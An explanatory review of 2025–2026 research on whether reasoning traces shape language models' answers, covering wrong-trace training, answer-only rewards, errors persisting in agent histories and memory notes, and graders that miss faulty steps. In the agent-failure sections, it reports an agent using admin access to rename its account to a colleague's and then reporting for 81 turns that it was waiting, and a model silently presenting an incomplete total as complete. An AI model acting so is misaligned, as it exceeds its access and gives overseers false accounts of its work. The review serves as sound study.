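They may have helped the model to learn. A search record from another maze still contains thousands of examples of how coordinates change from one cell to the next, and a model that starts from random weights has to learn this from somewhere. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a much larger model that had already learned from ordinary text. It needed no such help:

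| Training for Qwen3-8B | Wilson | Long corridors | Random walls | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 0.2 | 61.5 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.3 | 6.0 | 53.4 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 76.6 | 0.7 | 38.1 |

Trained on paths alone, the model solved nearly every Wilson maze, so a model of this size can find such paths without writing out the search. Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledge that its earlier training may have included similar mazes. They describe the results as largely consistent with those of the small models and point out that training on swapped traces greatly improved the model. But training on paths alone improved it about as much, and on caves it scored 23 points higher than with swapped traces. Correct traces gave better results than swapped ones on every type of maze.

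Irrelevant text might also help while the model is answering. Each extra token gives a transformer another position at which to process the question, and it can do many of these calculations in parallel. Puduppully and colleagues cite earlier work in which meaningless filler tokens worked nearly as well as a chain of thought on a task that splits into parallel parts. In that work, filler did not replace reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. Finding a path may be easier to do in parallel than a chain of sums.

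The tasks also differ in that a maze answer is a whole path, which the model writes one move at a time while reading its earlier moves, whereas an iGSM answer is one number. A maze model with a useless trace can therefore still do some step-by-step work as it writes the path, but an arithmetic model cannot do this as it writes its answer.

These explanations are compatible, and the published experiments don't separate them. Valmeekam and colleagues tested mazes with longer searches only on a model trained on correct traces. Testing a model trained on swapped traces on the same mazes would show whether it fails as the arithmetic model does when a problem needs more sequential work.

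A simpler experiment shows how a model comes to ignore its own steps. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained three-layer transformers on arithmetic problems modulo 97 with one intermediate step. For example, 2 × 9 − 19 becomes 18 − 19, which becomes 96. In some training examples, they replaced the 18 with a random number but kept the correct answer. After training, they changed the step in new examples and checked whether the model's answer changed with it.

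When few of the training steps were wrong, the models calculated the answer from the written step. Above a critical share of wrong steps, they ignored the written step and calculated the answer directly from the question. Wang and colleagues attribute the preference for the written step to simplicity, because calculating the answer from it takes one operation instead of two. When the researchers made the questions longer, and so harder to answer directly, the models ignored the step less often.

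This result may also explain why swapping some of the training traces hurt accuracy on mazes more than swapping all of them. With 50,000 training mazes, the small model solved 65 percent of Wilson mazes when a quarter of its traces were swapped, 62 percent with half and 60 percent with three quarters. When all the traces were swapped, accuracy recovered to at least the level reached with correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that traces need to be consistent rather than correct. A model can learn to rely on traces that are always correct or ignore traces that are always wrong, but neither habit works reliably when the training data mixes the two.

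### Wrong steps in question answering

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) tested wrong traces on questions in ordinary language, using models already trained on general text. A correct trace named the type of question and quoted the facts needed to answer it, and a program could check both steps. The wrong traces gave a wrong type and irrelevant facts, followed by the right answer.

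In one example, a model trained on wrong traces had to say where else Morus Hasratyan worked while he was at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. The supplied facts included a job at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The model quoted a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959 but then correctly answered with the museum.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three sets of questions. CoTemp is about events that overlap in time, MARCO consists of real search queries with supporting passages, and bAbI contains simple reasoning puzzles.

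| Questions | Model | Answers only | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

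Wrong traces gave the best result in two of the seven rows, both on CoTemp with small models. They beat correct traces in one other row, by three questions out of 376. The paper's abstract claims only that wrong traces do not necessarily reduce accuracy, which the table supports. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same research group, summarizes the result more broadly, reporting that training on wrong traces outperformed training on correct ones. That is true for CoTemp with the two small models, but not for MARCO or for the largest model, which did worst with wrong traces.

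More surprisingly, training on correct traces often worked no better than training on answers alone. On CoTemp, it lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score by more than seven points. That model named the right type of question only 47 percent of the time and found the right facts 79 percent of the time. If it had learned to rely on its steps, its mistakes in them would have carried through to its answers, whereas a model trained on wrong traces would have learned to go back to the supplied facts. In most of these tasks, a model can read the answer directly from the facts, with little need for the steps.

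Two other results in the paper are weaker evidence than they seem. Bhambri and colleagues report that correct traces led to correct solutions for only 28 percent of test problems. As worded, this is a share of all problems, so it depends on how often the model wrote a correct trace and doesn't show how often a correct trace led to a correct answer. They also found no statistically significant association between correct traces and correct answers, but they tested only models trained on wrong traces, whose answers would not be expected to depend on the traces. The lack of a significant result also doesn't prove independence.

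### Rewarding only the answer

Developers can train a model on wrong steps without intending to, because reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer also rewards any wrong steps that come before a correct answer. Valmeekam and colleagues trained their maze models further in this way, using GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the more successful ones.

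Accuracy on the familiar mazes rose regardless of the traces a model had started with. The swapped Wilson model rose from 83.3 to 99.5 percent, with all its traces still invalid. The Wilson model trained on correct traces rose from 79.9 to 89.6 percent, and its trace validity stayed at 97 to 98 percent. The random-wall model trained on correct traces rose from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, but the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent.

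Multiplying the two figures shows that the model initially gave a correct path with a valid trace for 46 percent of the mazes, and afterwards for 39 percent. The training therefore replaced some valid traces with invalid ones, so the fall did not occur only because new correct answers came with invalid traces. The result for Wilson mazes was different, so answer-only rewards don't always have this effect.

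Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, studied the same kind of training on 40 puzzle tasks, mainly with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They measured how much an answer depends on its trace by cutting the trace after each token and making the model answer immediately. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the model's original answer after $k$ tokens of the trace, and $p_T$ its probability after the whole trace. The score is

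$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how far apart two probabilities are when each describes a yes-or-no outcome. If the answer is as likely at the start of the trace as at the end, the score is close to zero.

Training lowered this score on 19 of the 40 tasks. On 17 tasks it also lowered a second score, which measures whether another model can recover the answer from the trace without seeing the question. The second score is only loosely related to trace validity, because a trace can make the answer clear while leaving out steps. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On the tasks that ended with low scores, a model trained to answer without any trace did about as well. As in the mazes and the question-answering tests, the steps had little influence where the model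 could answer without them.

Yu and colleagues found two remedies. One is to train the model on a small set of good traces before reinforcement learning. The other is to add the two scores to the reward, which improved the scores without lowering accuracy. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) gives some support for the first remedy. One of its models stopped writing any reasoning partway through reinforcement learning but still received the reward. Models first trained on written reasoning continued to produce coherent traces under the same algorithm, although one of them gradually shortened its traces under a different algorithm.

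A developer can also reward the steps directly. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compared rewards for small models, and the one that produced the highest share of valid traces gave 90 percent of its weight to the steps and 10 percent to the answer. Still, only 60 percent of those traces were valid, and the test had 45 questions, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

### Whether readers should interpret the steps

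Kambhampati and colleagues conclude from the work on mazes and question answering that researchers should stop treating intermediate text as a record of thinking, and that users should not base their trust in an answer on how sensible the steps look. They accept that the text can have a meaning people understand, but argue that it need not, and that any such meaning may be a coincidence of the human writing in the training data. In their view, the text is an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, and it can do so without making sense to a reader. They recommend checking the answer independently.

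Some features of a trace do come from imitation. Earlier researchers noticed that iGSM models calculate only the quantities a question needs, and took this as a sign of planning. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on correct traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, needed or not, and the model then did the same. Solutions without unnecessary steps are therefore weak evidence of how a model selected its steps.

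The best reply is that the swapped-trace experiments show what a model can learn to do, not what models trained on sensible steps do. A model trained only on irrelevant traces has to ignore their content. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, models trained on mostly correct steps followed the steps they were given, even when the researchers had altered them. Planted errors in earlier experiments also changed many answers, especially on problems the model could not solve directly. On long iGSM problems, only models whose training traces were wholly or largely intact did much better than guessing.

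Kambhampati and colleagues could answer that a model may depend on its text even if the text doesn't mean what a reader thinks it means. The reasoning models that He and colleagues tested needed the contents of their traces but not the order of the sentences. This result refutes the claim that the content of the steps is irrelevant, but it doesn't refute the warning against reading the steps as a complete and literal account.

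It is uncertain how far the results apply to large models. The strongest evidence that wrong traces can be as good as correct ones comes from models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Correct traces did better in both experiments with 8-billion-parameter models, although those experiments covered only mazes and one set of questions. Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating from their small models to the leading systems. The evidence is also less varied than the number of papers suggests, because members of one group at Arizona State University took part in the maze, iGSM and question-answering studies and wrote the position paper.

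In the iGSM tests, correct answers came with invalid traces more often as the problems became harder. The experts who checked solutions for ProcessBench found the same trend in larger models, of up to 72 billion parameters. They judged proofs in ordinary language by a different standard, so only the direction of the trend is comparable.

Kambhampati and colleagues make an exception for agents. When an agent calls a tool, the program that receives the call must be able to interpret it, and the call may change the outside world in a way the agent cannot undo.

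## Errors in an agent's history and stored notes

An agent that reads a wrong value in its own earlier text may reuse it, and the error may also make new mistakes more likely, an effect called self-conditioning.

### New mistakes in a running sum

Sinha and colleagues tested for self-conditioning with a task that needs no outside knowledge or planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and writes the new total. If the total is 40 and the next word is worth 7, the right reply is 47.

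The researchers scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its own previous total. A model that had written 50 instead of the correct 40 would still get the next turn right if it added 7 and wrote 57. Only new mistakes lower the score under this measure.

Of seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

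The decline could have come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contains no errors, any decline since the first turn must come from length. Any further decline as the share of wrong replies rises is due to the errors, because the length stays the same.

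Sinha and colleagues found both effects. Larger models were less affected by length, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. But the accuracy of these three also fell as the share of wrong replies rose, so scale did not remove self-conditioning. They suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn a task from examples in its prompt, since a model that is better at continuing patterns is also more likely to continue a pattern of mistakes.

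Thinking before each turn removed the effect. With thinking mode on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove it, so the training probably matters. Another possible reason is that the system deletes each turn's trace before the next turn begins, so the model has to reason without its earlier traces.

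The thinking models' traces did not refer back to their earlier totals. Without using them, a model would have to add up the values of all the earlier words again to get the right total. It could do so here because the words were still in the context. An agent that has replaced its history with a summary may not be able to.

Gemma 3 12B also kept going for longer when it could see only the most recent turns, and it did better the shorter the visible history was. This works for a running sum because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, which is rarely true of a real project. Telling models to recheck the total before each turn was less useful. It helped the Gemma models at first, but the rechecking filled their context windows sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

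These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably last much longer on this task. Holding length fixed while varying the errors is still a useful way to test them.

### Repeating an earlier answer

In the running sum, each turn has a new answer, so copying an old one doesn't help. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, tested a case where the question stays the same, so the model can copy its earlier answer. They asked a question, inserted a wrong answer as the model's own reply, repeated this exchange up to ten times, and then asked the question again. The user never objected to the wrong answer.

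Three open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from six datasets. One planted mistake lowered their accuracy by 10 to 42 percent, depending on the model, and five lowered it by 24 to 62 percent. Accuracy also fell for three larger commercial models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by an average of 37 percent on problems about shapes, and 36 percent on programming problems after five planted mistakes. The 36 percent figure overstates the loss on ordinary work, because each model was given programming problems it had failed at its first attempt.

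Many of the wrong answers were copies of the planted one. The table gives the share of wrong answers that matched it on a set of graduate-level science questions, for the least and most affected of seven open models.

| Planted wrong replies | Least affected model | Most affected model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 87% |
| 5 | 65% | 94% |
| 10 | 75% | 99% |

Nam and colleagues write that more than 75 percent of wrong choices repeated an error from the context. Each question had three wrong options, so about 33 percent of wrong choices would match by chance. The share exceeds 75 percent for all seven models only after ten planted replies, and for just one model after two.

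The wrong answers planted in the history were random options, including ones the model might never have chosen itself. Models also settled on planted answers that were right, so they seem to repeat what is in the history whether or not it is true.

Nam and colleagues found that a model's usual accuracy on a question was a poor predictor of whether it would adopt the planted answer. Jia and Mu, by contrast, found that planted reasoning steps propagated more often when the task was hard for the model. The results may differ because Nam and colleagues planted finished answers, which even a capable model can copy without solving the problem.

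Training can reduce the copying. Nam and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on questions whose context already contained wrong answers. When tested with three planted mistakes in its context, Gemma 2 2B answered 88 percent of school science questions correctly, compared with 71 percent when it had the same training without planted mistakes. However, the trained models did not reliably get better at correcting their own failed attempts. Wu, Kapur and colleagues found the same when they trained models on planted arithmetic errors. Ignoring a bad answer only restores the ability a model already had, which may not be enough to solve a problem it has failed.

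### Carrying a wrong count forward

A model can also process every new step correctly and still be wrong throughout. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, the model had to copy a code, add two numbers and write how many records it had processed so far. Without intervention, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps on one machine or in another 8,000 on a second.

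Serval then changed the count in one of the model's own replies, shortly after step 100, to be 10 too high and continued the run to step 200. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. Sinha and colleagues' measure would have given it a perfect score on each of those turns, because it kept adding 1 to its previous count.

All the earlier records were still in the context, so the model had the information to find the true count. But counting a hundred records without writing out the steps is hard, and the task required the model to keep a running count. Serval points out that the result doesn't show whether the model treated the old number as correct, followed a rule of adding 1, or just continued a pattern.

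A reminder such as "last valid counter = 112" before every later message returned all 20 runs to the true count within two steps. Serval then ran a harder test, in which a block of irrelevant text before each message kept disturbing the count. The table shows four versions of this test, each with 20 runs of 200 steps.

| Text added to the irrelevant block | Runs with a wrong count | Replies with a wrong count |
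|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 37% |
| Neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 | 43% |
| One reminder, after the first error | 15 | 21% |
| A reminder before every message | 0 | 0% |

A single reminder was unreliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, four stayed correct to the end, four recovered for at least five steps but later went wrong again, and five never recovered. The other two could not be judged because the recovery was too brief or the reminder came too late. The irrelevant text continued after the reminder, so some of the relapses may have been new errors rather than a return of the old one.

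The reminders came from a program that had the true count. A developer can easily supply such a program to count records, but few of the beliefs in an agent's history are as easy to check.

### Notes that lose their source

When an agent starts a new session from a note, it can use only what the note contains. In *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon (2026) studied how this limit affects the chance of correcting an error later.

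In one problem, a shopper buys 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, which comes to $46. After a planted remark that the pens cost $27 in all, the model concludes that the total is $55. In the next session, the model receives only a short note from the first session and a correction saying that the pens subtotal is wrong and needs rechecking. The model can calculate the correct $18 for the pens and $46 in total if the note lists the items and prices, but not if it contains only the $55 total.

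With the shortest notes, Llama-3.1-8B recovered the right total in 99 percent of runs and Grok 4.3 in 100 percent when the note kept the items. Neither model ever did when the note kept only the conclusion, even after filler was added to make it at least as long. Kwon accepts that this failure follows from the definition, since no model can add up prices it doesn't have. The experiment is more informative about what models do when they can't recover.

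Llama and Grok always declined to answer when the note was blank, but when it contained the wrong total, Llama gave a wrong answer 17 percent of the time and Grok 57 percent. Kwon concludes that a memory with this kind of error is worse than an empty one. This was true of four of the eight models. The other four, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, declined to answer in both cases.

The models' caution depended on being allowed to decline. Many agents pass their answers to a program through a form with required fields. When Kwon made the answer a required number, GPT-5.4 entered the old wrong total 72 percent of the time, Claude Opus 85 percent and Claude Sonnet 100 percent. With a blank note, the forced answers were also wrong, but none matched the old total. This matters because a later step might take a repeated total as confirmation.

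Kwon found a similar pattern on τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customers' orders. The agent had notes about an exchange of goods and had to make the right exchange after a correction. Across eight models, it did so in 76 percent of runs when the note kept the customer's specification and in 6 percent when it kept only the earlier decision. When the note kept only the decision and a rule required the agent to take some action, GPT-5.4 always handed the case to a human if it had a tool for doing so. Without that tool, GPT-5.4 made the wrong exchange 79 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so 4 percent of the time and usually refused to act. These figures come from only 12 cases, repeated under different conditions.

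Ordinary summaries can be better than the notes that Kwon constructed. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote a running summary with LangChain, a common software library, it later recovered the right total in 38 percent of runs. When Claude Sonnet wrote the summary instead, Llama recovered the total in 88 percent of runs, because Sonnet kept the items and prices. Mem0, which extracts separate facts, did badly with either model as the writer. Its memories contained, on average, 38 numbers that had not appeared in the original session. Some were correct calculations and others were made up, and the real prices were hard to find among them.

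Keeping the wrong conclusion in the note alongside the source did little harm. Llama recovered in 95 percent of these runs, and Claude Sonnet and Opus recovered in all of them. Dropping the conclusion matters mainly when the note doesn't have room for both.

### Errors that pass from note to note

Kwon also used a chain of purchases to test how an error spreads when an agent keeps rewriting its notes. At each step, the agent sees one purchase and is asked for the running total. The system then compresses everything into a note of at most 200 characters, which is all that carries over to the next step. Kwon planted a wrong subtotal at the first step and gave the correction after the last step. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B before the slash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 after it.

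| Steps in the chain | Wrong totals, notes without the source | Recovered after correction, notes without the source | Recovered after correction, notes with the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 / 0.8 | 12% / 19% | 100% / 100% |
| 2 | 1.5 / 1.4 | 17% / 12% | 88% / 100% |
| 4 | 3.0 / 3.0 | 8% / 0% | 75% / 69% |
| 8 | 7.3 / 7.0 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

In the eight-step chains, about seven totals were wrong. The same chains without a planted error had no wrong totals, so repeated compression did not create errors by itself.

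A running total is close to the worst case for this kind of spread, because each total includes the one before. A wrong price for pens would do less damage if the project's next task were to book a flight. The more general result is that the correction came too late, when the note no longer contained the purchases and neither model could reconstruct them.

Keeping the source worked only when all of it fit. Eight purchases did not fit into 200 characters, and recovery fell to zero for both models. In a separate test with single notes, raising the limit from 300 to 600 characters increased the number of purchases a note could hold from about 5 to about 14. Once even one purchase was missing, a better model made no difference, because the exact total depends on every purchase.

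An incomplete source also creates a new kind of error. In all 96 runs where some purchases were missing, Claude Opus added up the rest and presented the result as the total, with no warning. Because this wrong total was new, comparing it with the old one would not have exposed the problem. When a line was added stating how many of the original items the note had kept, Opus flagged the gap or declined to answer in 94 of 96 runs, but Llama did so in only 6 of 96.

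A program can make the check without relying on the reader. While the full list is still available, the program calculates the total from the list and again from the shortened note, and rejects the note if the totals differ. This caught all 456 incomplete notes in Kwon's tests. The method requires an answer that a program can calculate, so it would not work for a note about why a customer was unhappy.

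### The memory route and the conversation route

In a conversation, an error can persist through the user's later messages as well as through the assistant's stored memory. If an assistant wrongly tells a user that a meeting is on Tuesday, it may store that date, and the user may then ask what to prepare by Monday night. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate these two routes.

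They built conversations of 15 turns, with a language model playing the user. At the third turn they prepared two versions of the assistant's reply that differed in one claim, which was right in one version and wrong in the other. The program that updates the memory received one version, and the simulated user received one version, not necessarily the same. This gives four conversations:

| Version stored in memory | Version the user sees | What it measures |
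|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The comparison case |
| Wrong | Right | The memory route |
| Right | Wrong | The conversation route |
| Wrong | Wrong | Both routes together |

Each conversation then continued by itself for 12 turns. The difference between the first row and any other row is the effect of the error through that other row's route.

With both routes open, the error raised the share of Qwen2.5-7B's ordinary replies that contained the false claim by 58 percentage points on the next turn, and by 4 points after 12 turns. For OLMo-3-7B, the effect fell from 64 to 7 points. Much of this decline may have occurred because the conversation moved to other subjects. The effect lasted longer when the researchers asked directly about the false claim, so an error that no longer appears in ordinary replies can still affect the answer to a direct question.

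The memory route had a larger and longer-lasting effect than the conversation route in both models. Part of this difference comes from how the cases were selected. Xiao and colleagues kept only conversations in which the wrong version had entered the memory, 125 of 144 for Qwen and 120 for OLMo. They did not apply a similar filter to the conversation route, so in some cases the simulated user may have ignored the false claim and asked about something else.

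A repair experiment with Qwen avoids some of this difficulty by measuring the effect that remains after each route is cleaned. Three turns after the error, the researchers restored the memory, the conversation, or both to what they would have been without it. They then measured how much more often the model gave the false claim when asked directly, averaged over the remaining turns.

| Repair | Remaining effect | Reduction |
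|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 points | – |
| Conversation only | 12.9 points | 27.5% |
| Memory only | 5.3 points | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.3 points | 98.3% |

Correcting the stored note removes most of the error's effect, but a user who still believes the false claim can bring it back. The experiment shows what a perfect repair would achieve, but a real system has no error-free copy of the conversation to restore and must first find out which claim is false.

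The design of the memory also affected how long errors lasted. One version rewrote a single summary after every turn, and the error gradually disappeared from it. Another stored each exchange separately and looked up the three most relevant ones, and the false entry stayed in it. Rewriting gives an error more chances to drop out, but in Kwon's experiments it also removed the evidence needed for a correction.

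### Where errors begin in real failures

Researchers planted the errors in these experiments, mostly in short, artificial tasks. Records of failed runs contain natural errors, but researchers have to work out afterwards which error mattered.

In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recorded every operation in four memory systems as they answered questions about long histories. Human annotators examined 160 failures to find the earliest faulty operation whose correction would have made the answer correct. Mem0, one of the four, often failed while extracting or updating memories. It kept general statements about a user but dropped the details, and it sometimes gave an old memory a new date without changing its content. A system that stored the original messages and searched them had no extraction errors, but it often failed to find the right message. All four systems also gave some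 wrong answers after finding the right material.

Locating the fault helped with repair. Deng and colleagues rewrote Mem0's prompts in an automatic loop, changing only those involved in the operation their tool had identified as faulty. Mem0's score on one set of questions rose from 59 to 67 percent. When the loop ran without the tool's diagnosis, the score fell to 45 percent.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues traced errors through 95 failed runs of teams of agents, most of which were trying to answer questions with web searches and other tools. Claude read the whole record of each run and marked the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure. The median fault occurred 18 percent of the way through, or about the second step of a nine-step run, a typical length for most of the sample. The failure became visible a median of 67 percent of the run later.

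The method favours early faults because Claude had to name the earliest one. In 37 of the 88 runs that also had human labels, Claude placed the origin before the step that humans had called decisive. The two labels are defined differently, so an earlier origin isn't necessarily a mistake, but automatic tracing is far from reliable. In Deng and colleagues' tests, the best automatic method picked the same faulty operation as the human annotators in only 46 percent of cases, although the records in those tests were much longer and harder to search than the ones here.

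Some failures had little to do with the agents' reasoning. In one group of 58 runs, a text search showed that a content filter had stopped the lead agent in 26. The surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. Someone who blamed these failures on an earlier mistake could easily have been wrong.

Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks to estimate how many involved self-conditioning, in which one mistake leads to more. They looked for agents that repeated earlier mistakes until the run failed, and judged that about 20 percent of failures fit this pattern on GAIA (general research questions), 33 percent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). An agent may also repeat an action because it can't find a better one, so these figures don't establish that the earlier mistakes caused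 the later ones.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, collected more than 3,100 agent runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. One of their seven categories of failure is "history error accumulation", in which later steps build on an earlier mistake. In a database example, an agent created an intermediate table but forgot to exclude deleted records. Every later analysis used that table, so all the results were too high. But they identify poor planning and forgotten instructions as the main problems in long tasks. Removing errors from the history can't fix forgetting, because the instructions are correct but the agent has stopped following them.

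### What feedback from tools and the environment does

A failed test or an error message can contradict a false statement in an agent's history, which gives the agent a reason to reconsider it. But many errors produce no contradicting evidence. The database query that included deleted records was valid, so the database ran it without reporting an error. A test for the expected number of records could have caught the mistake.

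Agents also overlook feedback they do receive. In another of Wang, Bai and colleagues' examples, a command failed because the agent lacked permission, but the agent assumed it had worked and issued more commands that depended on it.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that in 72 percent of the 95 failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88 percent of those runs, no agent acted on the evidence. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31 percent of all the runs, but no response removed the error.

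We can't estimate how often feedback works from these figures, because the sample contains only failures. If an agent noticed a failed test, fixed its mistake and finished the task, its run would not be in the data. A proper estimate would require running the same agents on the same tasks with and without the feedback, which none of these audits did. The figures do show that agents often fail even when evidence contradicting their mistake is clearly visible to them.

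In one of the paper's examples, an agent kept a mistaken belief despite such evidence. The agent, working in a simulated company, had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and waited for Alex to reply. The chat displayed the wrong names twice, but the agent reported for 81 more turns that it was still waiting.

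Feedback seems most dependable when it states the correct value and arrives at every step, as Serval's reminders did, or when a program can reject a bad note before the agent uses it. Even then, correcting the agent's beliefs may not be enough. The renamed account in the chat would have stayed renamed even if the agent had realised its mistake. Claude judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In another 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again after the restart.

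## What graders and human readers can learn from the steps

The records of failed agent runs often contained evidence of a mistake, but no agent acted on that evidence. People and grading models outside the run can read the same text. Developers use grading models to compare systems and to set rewards in training, and those rewards do little to discourage errors that graders miss.

### Three ways to score a response

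A grader can compare the final answer with a reference answer, check whether the steps form a correct derivation, or judge how coherent the text is. *TrustJudge* (2025) has separate grading instructions for factuality and coherence. The coherence instruction covers logical flow, structure and consistency of argument, but not truth. A fluency instruction in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) explicitly tells the grader not to penalize false claims. Such instructions make sense for measuring one quality at a time, but they mean that a high coherence or fluency score is not evidence that the text is true.

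The table applies the three scores to the right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12 cm, whose perimeter is 30 cm.

| Steps | Answer | Example | Answer score | Step score | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Right | 5 + 12 + 13 = 30, answer 30 | High | High | High |
| Valid | Wrong | 5 + 12 + 13 = 30, answer 33 | Low | High | Low, if the grader notices the mismatch |
| Invalid | Right | Longest side 16, answer 30 | High | Low | Low, if the grader notices the mismatch |
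| Invalid | Wrong | 5 + 12 + 16 = 33, answer 33 | Low | Low | High |

The coherence score favours propagation because everything in the last row follows from the false 16, which makes the text consistent. A model that silently bypasses the 16 contradicts its own text, and one that writes "Wait, that should be 13" interrupts the argument. Rewarding coherence alone could therefore teach a model to carry its mistakes through to the final answer. This is a prediction from the table, not an experimental result, but reasoning models did become less accurate when von Recum and colleagues edited the hedging out of their traces.

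Scoring only the answer has a different drawback, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares to exams that reward bluffing. Suppose two models have learned the same facts, but when unsure, one answers "I don't know" and the other guesses. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores zero, a guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average, so the model that guesses gets the higher score. If a wrong answer instead lost a point, a guess would average $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ points, and guessing would score better than "I don't know" only when $p$ was above one half.

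Kalai and colleagues argue that models continue to make things up partly because most benchmarks give no credit for admitting uncertainty. They asked an open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. The same incentive applies to facts inside a trace, because a model that invents a date and happens to reach the right answer gets full marks, while one that writes that it can't recall the date and stops gets none.

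### CoT-Pass@k and its audit

One metric gives credit only for the first row of the table, where both the steps and the answer are right. It builds on Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem has the right answer. If a model makes $n$ attempts and $c$ of them are right, the estimate is

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

If two of four attempts are right, only one of the six possible pairs of attempts contains no right answer, so Pass@2 is 5/6, or 83 percent. *CoT-Pass@k* uses the same formula, but $c$ counts only attempts that have the right answer and whose steps a grading model approves. If the grader approves only one of the two right attempts, three of the six pairs contain no approved attempt, and the score falls to 50 percent.

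Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed the CoT-Pass@k metric in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They wanted to settle whether reinforcement learning only makes a model use its existing reasoning more often. Some researchers had concluded that it does because, although trained models usually beat their base models on a single attempt, the base models often catch up when both get many attempts. Wen and colleagues replied that many of the base models' right answers come from faulty reasoning. By CoT-Pass@k, the trained model they tested stayed ahead of its base model at every $k$ up to 1,024.

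Wen and colleagues' conclusion depends on whether their grader, an 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, can recognise faulty reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested this with 720 correct solutions to school and competition mathematics problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. They made four altered copies of each solution and used Wen and colleagues' grading prompt, which instructs the grader to focus on the reasoning process and look for errors even if the final answer is correct. Each grader judged every copy three times, and the majority verdict was used. The table shows the share of solutions approved. R1-distill is Wen and colleagues' grader, and the other two are larger models.

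| Version of the solution | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.9% | 97.8% | 90.1% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93.1% | 98.2% | 91.9% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 85.1% | 92.1% | 86.7% |
| Final answer changed, reasoning intact | 18.1% | 34.3% | 70.6% |
| Same wrong answer throughout | 24.6% | 54.2% | 61.8% |

CoT-Pass@k applies the grader only to solutions with right answers, so only the first three rows affect the metric. In those rows, the graders approved the damaged solutions almost as often as the sound ones, and changing a number made no measurable difference.

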